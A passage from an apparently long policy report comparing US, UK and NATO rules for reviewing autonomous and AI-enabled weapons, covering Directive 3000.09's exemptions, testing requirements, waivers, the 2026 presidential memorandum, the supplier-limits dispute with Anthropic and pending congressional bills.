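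The team can't use that argument to avoid review if it also intends the longer searches. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior approval as a whole, even if most units only ever use mode A. The team could avoid the approval requirement by building a version without mode B. But the exemption depends on how the department *intends* the weapon to function, so a team might instead keep mode B's software on board, lock it, and declare that it doesn't intend to use it.

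The directive partly closes that loophole by requiring commanders to get any required senior approval before they use or modify a weapon. Unlocking mode B in the field without that approval would break this rule. A lock that only the manufacturer can open would be better protection than the rule alone, since a unit under attack may unlock the mode without checking the directive.

### The exemptions

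Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review and go through ordinary procurement:

| Exempt weapon | An example | Does the munition qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no mode meant to work autonomously | A munition with only mode A | Only without mode B |
| Supervised defence of a base, vehicle or ship with people in it, against urgent or saturation attacks on it | A gun that fires at 60 incoming drones | No, because it hunts for targets and may have no supervisor |
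| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles or vessels | A gun that protects a robotic boat | No, for the same reasons |
| Non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment | A jammer that disables drones | No, because it carries a warhead |

The second and third exemptions apply only to weapons that attack equipment and whose operators can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. They cover situations much like the British ministry's example of a ship facing hypersonic missiles. The ministry used that example to argue against any fixed rule, whereas the Pentagon kept its rule and made an exception for such cases. However, the American rule requires approval of the weapon, not of each attack, so an approved weapon can attack many times without further approval.

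### Who signs, and what they have to see

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the US armed forces. Before the weapon enters operational use, the same officials review it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff supports them, and the army can ask it whether a weapon needs review.

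The first review is required only before formal development, which starts at a fixed approval point called Milestone B for a major programme and after the preliminary design review for others. The team could therefore build and fly an experimental munition before any of the three officials had considered it. By then, changing the camera or the radio might be expensive.

The two reviews cover much the same subjects, but the officials look for a sound design in the first and proof that it works in the second.

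| Subject | Before development | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets people exercise it | Trials have shown that trained people can exercise it with the real screen and procedures |
| Time and area | The munition will finish or break off within the commander's limits | Realistic tests assess whether it performs as intended |
| People and objects that are not targets | The way it selects and attacks targets accounts for the risk to them | Testing reflects the consequences of an unintended attack |
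| Correction | Plans exist for testing and for responsible use of AI | The team can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour |
| Changing conditions | The design reduces the likelihood and effects of failure | Somebody monitors changes in the surroundings, the data and the use |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

For mode B, the requirement on people who are not targets is the hardest to meet. The officials would ask about the no-attack strip, the closed roads and the automatic abort. They would probably also ask about jamming, because the department lists jamming, decoys and communication loss among the causes of failure. A team that lowered its risk estimate by assuming a working radio link would have trouble defending that estimate to them.

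The department wants unintended attacks reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It does not expect the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking. Its policy contains no figure for what is acceptable, so the three officials have to decide whether one lorry in 100 or one in 10,000 is too many.

A modified weapon needs both reviews again if the change takes it outside what the officials approved. The directive lists changes to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. Adapting the munition for towns would clearly count. A monthly software update might not, so the army would need to compare each version with the approved one, as with the legal review. If the munition stayed the same, an enemy's new decoy would not by itself trigger a senior review, but the army would still have to consider whether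 the munition needed more tests.

### Testing against an enemy who adapts

The testing rules apply to both modes A and B, and to every route by which the department buys weapons. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. A set of 6,000 recorded pictures alone would not satisfy this requirement. Somebody also has to build decoys, jam the link and change tactics after seeing what the munition does.

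Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. If an enemy discovers that a frame of canvas and wire attracts the munition, the army will want corrected software within days. But testers must confirm that each change has not weakened a critical safety feature, and a three-week retest would leave units with the faulty version in the meantime. The team should have a short set of essential tests ready before the first update, and restrict the munition's use until the longer tests are finished.

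A new mode may need much more testing. The department treats a weapon as a set of operating states with rules for moving between them, and changing those rules may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. Letting the munition switch from mode A to mode B in flight would change the rules, even if the recognition software stayed the same.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, sets the standards for realistic trials and for collecting data after a weapon enters service. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Smaller test teams could still check the paperwork, but building decoys and flying munitions into jamming takes people and money. The armed services, which want the weapons,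 would have to do more of this testing themselves.

### Waivers and the missing record

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The waiver covers the review and the approvals, but not the rules on design and testing or the duty to carry out a legal review, so the army could not use one to field an untested munition. Without the senior review, however, there might be nobody outside the army to notice that the tests were poor.

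Congress has enacted a provision, listed in the AI law database AGORA, that requires the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days of the date it is granted. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it should last. The munition could therefore be in combat for four weeks before Congress heard of the waiver.

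It is unknown how often officials have used the main review. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Perhaps no service had tried to build such a weapon, or teams had designed theirs to fit the exemptions. The department has said little since. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes it as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

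### Where human oversight drops out of software buying

The senior review makes human judgment a fixed part of the process, but only for autonomous weapons. A munition with only mode A would not need the review, and neither would most software that recommends targets. Such software is often not a weapon under the directive, and even as part of one, it would be semi-autonomous if an operator chose the targets. For these systems, the ordinary acquisition rules have to ensure that somebody designs the human role properly.

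*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software. Lugo and Davis devised a hypothetical program that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. They took it through the planning stage on paper, recording which documents its team would have to write and what the rules required in them. For comparison, they did the same with conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

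Their method splits the job into five concerns. Guidance counted as explicit if it gave the team a direct instruction, a responsible person, a trigger for a decision or required content. It counted as partial if it was relevant but too general to apply in a repeatable way, and absent if there was nothing useful. The targeting program received these ratings:

| Concern | Rating | What was missing |
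|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Required content on where data came from, how good the labels are and which version the team used |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, provided the team finds the separate guidance on testing AI |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Monitoring and updates | Partial | Set points at which worsening performance leads to retraining or a new approval |
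| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or a review gate |

The department addresses human oversight in its AI strategy and a set of ethical principles, which call for accountability, limits on use and ways to disengage a system. But the pathway does not turn these principles into a document that the team must write or a question that it must answer before development starts. A manager could finish the planning stage without showing that an operator could override the software. Lugo and Davis conclude that the result depends on local interpretation, so one office may do this work well while another overlooks it.

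The flight planner had no comparable problem because its users check a route against known inputs such as fuel, weight and weather, and ordinary software tests cover that. A person reviewing a proposed target has to recognise when the software is working outside familiar conditions, which is much harder to specify.

Lugo and Davis studied documents, not projects, so their results can't show how often real teams leave oversight out. One analyst assigned all the ratings, and another analyst might have rated some concerns differently. They looked only at planning, using the rules in force in November 2025. Their list of principal documents does not include Directive 3000.09, which would add requirements for any program that counts as a weapon. However, the directive's gate would not apply to their imaginary program, because a human chooses its targets.

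They recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with required content on data, retraining and human oversight. For mode A, the most useful addition would be a short oversight plan covering the number of munitions per operator, the time for each decision and the results operators must reach in trials. A reviewer could stop the project if it lacked this plan.

### A way to organise the evidence

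The department's AI office has proposed something that could fill part of this gap. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, build the whole case for a system around explicit claims, each with an argument and evidence. The top claim is that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk throughout its life, as long as people use it within its defined scope. The team breaks this down into smaller claims that somebody can check. For mode A they might include the following:

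- The software mislabels fewer than 0.05% of civilian vehicles. The evidence is nearly 6,000 independent trials without a failure.
- Operators stop most of the bad attacks that the software proposes. The evidence is the field trial with 30 operators and staged events.
- Smoke does not defeat the operator and the automatic abort together. The evidence is a set of flights through smoke.
- These claims remain true after updates. The evidence is the fixed set of old test cases and a monthly check of the logs.

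The work has three phases. In the first, the team describes the system, sets out how people and the AI interact, defines the claims, and decides who will judge the evidence. In the second, it tests and improves the system until the reviewers accept the case. In the third, it monitors the system in use and reassesses it periodically, after major changes, and when new risks appear.

Kapusta and colleagues argue that separate reviews can each pass a system and still miss a serious fault. For example, the munition's security team might test whether an enemy can break into the radio link while its safety team checks the fuse. Neither would necessarily ask whether a pattern painted on a tarpaulin could make the munition dive at a farm. A single case makes this gap easier to see, because the claim that the munition resists deception would have no evidence behind it. It should also save time, since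 one test report can serve several reviewers.

However, the framework sets no performance thresholds and does not prescribe who should do what. A system counts as assured when the "relevant stakeholders" have enough confidence and accept the case, and the team decides who those stakeholders are in its own plan. If the team named only officers who wanted the munition quickly, those officers could accept weak evidence. Kapusta and colleagues also acknowledge that teams need more detail before they can apply the process. Their assurance plan could be the document that Lugo and Davis found missing, and acceptance of the case could be the gate, but only if the department made both compulsory.

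### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, on AI in national security. In section 3, he gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

An annual review makes sense for rules about a technology that changes this fast. CSIS also wants the new definitions to treat the chain of software that finds and processes targets as a weapon system itself, which would cover some software that the present text leaves out. Tan likewise favours updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

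Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order to ask how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgment. He described these risks as dangers to American and allied troops, who would be the first to suffer if a munition mistook friendly tanks for enemy ones. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, objects that the department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Annual reviews will give the department more occasions to do so.

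The number of weapons that might need review is likely to grow. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that a July memo from Hegseth created a single manager for the department's uncrewed systems. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of these systems across the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability. The memo also states that the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation the command needs.

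More weapons would mean more work for the same few reviewers. If 30 new or modified autonomous weapons a year each needed both reviews, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman would have 60 reviews a year, more than one a week on top of their other duties. The department could hire more specialists to prepare the cases, approve families of similar weapons together, or widen the exemptions, which would be the quickest option but would remove the most scrutiny.

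### The dispute over suppliers' limits

The 2026 changes also affect what a supplier may put in its contract. On 9 January, as part of a new AI strategy, Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept any lawful military use of their models. In February this led to a public dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions, which barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons.

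The department argued that commanders answer to an elected government, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations they can carry out. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI makes possible.

In his June memorandum, Trump sided with the department. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes it as a call for closer work with AI companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Agencies must also ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that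 American forces depend on, according to the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

Of these two demands, the ban on disabling or changing a system without approval resembles the terms suggested earlier for the British contract, and the same reasons support it. But it needs an emergency procedure so that a supplier who finds a dangerous fault at night can get permission to fix it before morning.

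The demand that makers allow any lawful use is more contentious. A British team can accept a recognition model whose maker allows only mode A, but an American agency following the memorandum would have to end the contract, even if it had no plans to use mode B. Ending the contract would avoid a later argument over what the maker's limit meant, but the agency might lose the best model and the maker's warning that the software is not good enough to attack unaided.

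"Lawful" is also a looser standard than it may sound, because Directive 3000.09 is a policy and an attack could break it without breaking the law. A supplier that signed a contract relying on the directive's requirement for human judgment would have no promise that the requirement would last. The contract could deal with this by naming the directive and its date, but the department would probably resist being tied to an old version.

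### What Congress might add

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add specific requirements. The Arms Control Association reports that weapons would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or stop an attack, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would also make the senior review a legal requirement, create a database of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

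Under this text, whether mode B complies would depend on what it means to "include" a way to stop an attack. If the munition only has to be designed with one, mode B would comply, because the munition has a recall signal. If somebody must always be able to use that signal, mode B would fail whenever an enemy jammed the link. Since jamming is the reason for having mode B, Congress ought to say which meaning it intends.

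Some members of Congress want stricter rules. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* describes a bill from Senator Adam Schiff that would protect whistleblowers and give a human commander the final say over any action by an autonomous weapon. The bill would probably allow Mode B only if a decision at launch counted as the final say.

The House committee's version is shorter. According to the Arms Control Association, it tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves more of the decisions to the department. The two chambers must agree on one text before any of this becomes law. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged them to include strong safeguards.

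### Working with Britain and talking to China

Britain and the United States began a partnership on AI and autonomy in September 2026. If the two armies share weapons such as the munition, each will still have to satisfy its own rules. The US Army could not rely on British approval of mode B, because Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that the department buys as well as those it develops. It might need only the second American review, since the first comes before the department itself develops a weapon. The Americans would then not see the munition until its design was finished. The British team could prepare by recording its evidence under the headings that the American reviewers use.

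If an American munition went through the UK process, the RAISO's usual check on foreign AI would apply, and American approval would not settle whether people had meaningful control over the weapon's effects. The American team would also need permission under US rules on transferring weapons and sensitive technology, and those rules might prevent it from sharing the model's error rates.

The reported understanding with China is much less specific. Voice of America reported that after Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement. A commander who launches mode B is involved in the decision, so neither government would have to give up such weapons to keep to the agreement. A written text could at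 least define "involved", including whether choosing a search area is enough.

### The three sets of rules side by side

| | UK | NATO | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for review | Any AI project in scope, with closer attention to weapons | AI that NATO or an ally develops or considers using | An autonomous weapon outside the four exemptions |
| Approving level | Depends on the risk rating, from the army to ministers | Each ally for its own weapons | Three named senior officials, before development and again before use |
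| Required evidence | Ethical risk assessment, tests across the stated conditions, an account of human control, legal review | A risk or impact assessment for NATO's own systems; certification is unfinished | Realistic tests against an adapting enemy, proof that people can exercise judgment, legal review |
| Contract duty | Suppliers must show competence and document their data | None in the six principles | Suppliers must accept any lawful use and may not disable or change a system without approval |
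| Public reporting | Not required, though the ministry published a summary in 2025 | Not required | Not required, though Congress must hear of waivers within 30 days |

The difference in triggers has the widest effect. The British rules are based on risk, so a program that only recommends targets needs an assessment and could go to the top of the ministry. Because the American review is triggered by autonomy, a program does not need it if a person approves each target, even with only ten seconds and an old photograph to go on. Maven reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target, and a similar system would not need senior review under Directive 3000.09 as long as people chose the targets. The British process is therefore more likely to expose a weak human check in mode A and in targeting software before anyone uses the system.

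For mode B, the American process is clearer. The team knows from the start that it needs two reviews and which officials will conduct them, and it can't avoid the reviews by arguing that its safeguards make the weapon low-risk. A British team could rate the same munition as moderate and keep the decision inside the army. If it rated the munition as severe, it would have trouble finding out who now has to approve it.

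The contract duties also differ. JSP 936 makes suppliers responsible for showing that their AI deserves confidence, while the 2026 American policy mainly aims to prevent suppliers from restricting or interrupting its use. A ministry could reasonably want both. A British team that buys an American model may find that the supplier has agreed to any lawful use by its largest customer but has never had to document where its training images came from.
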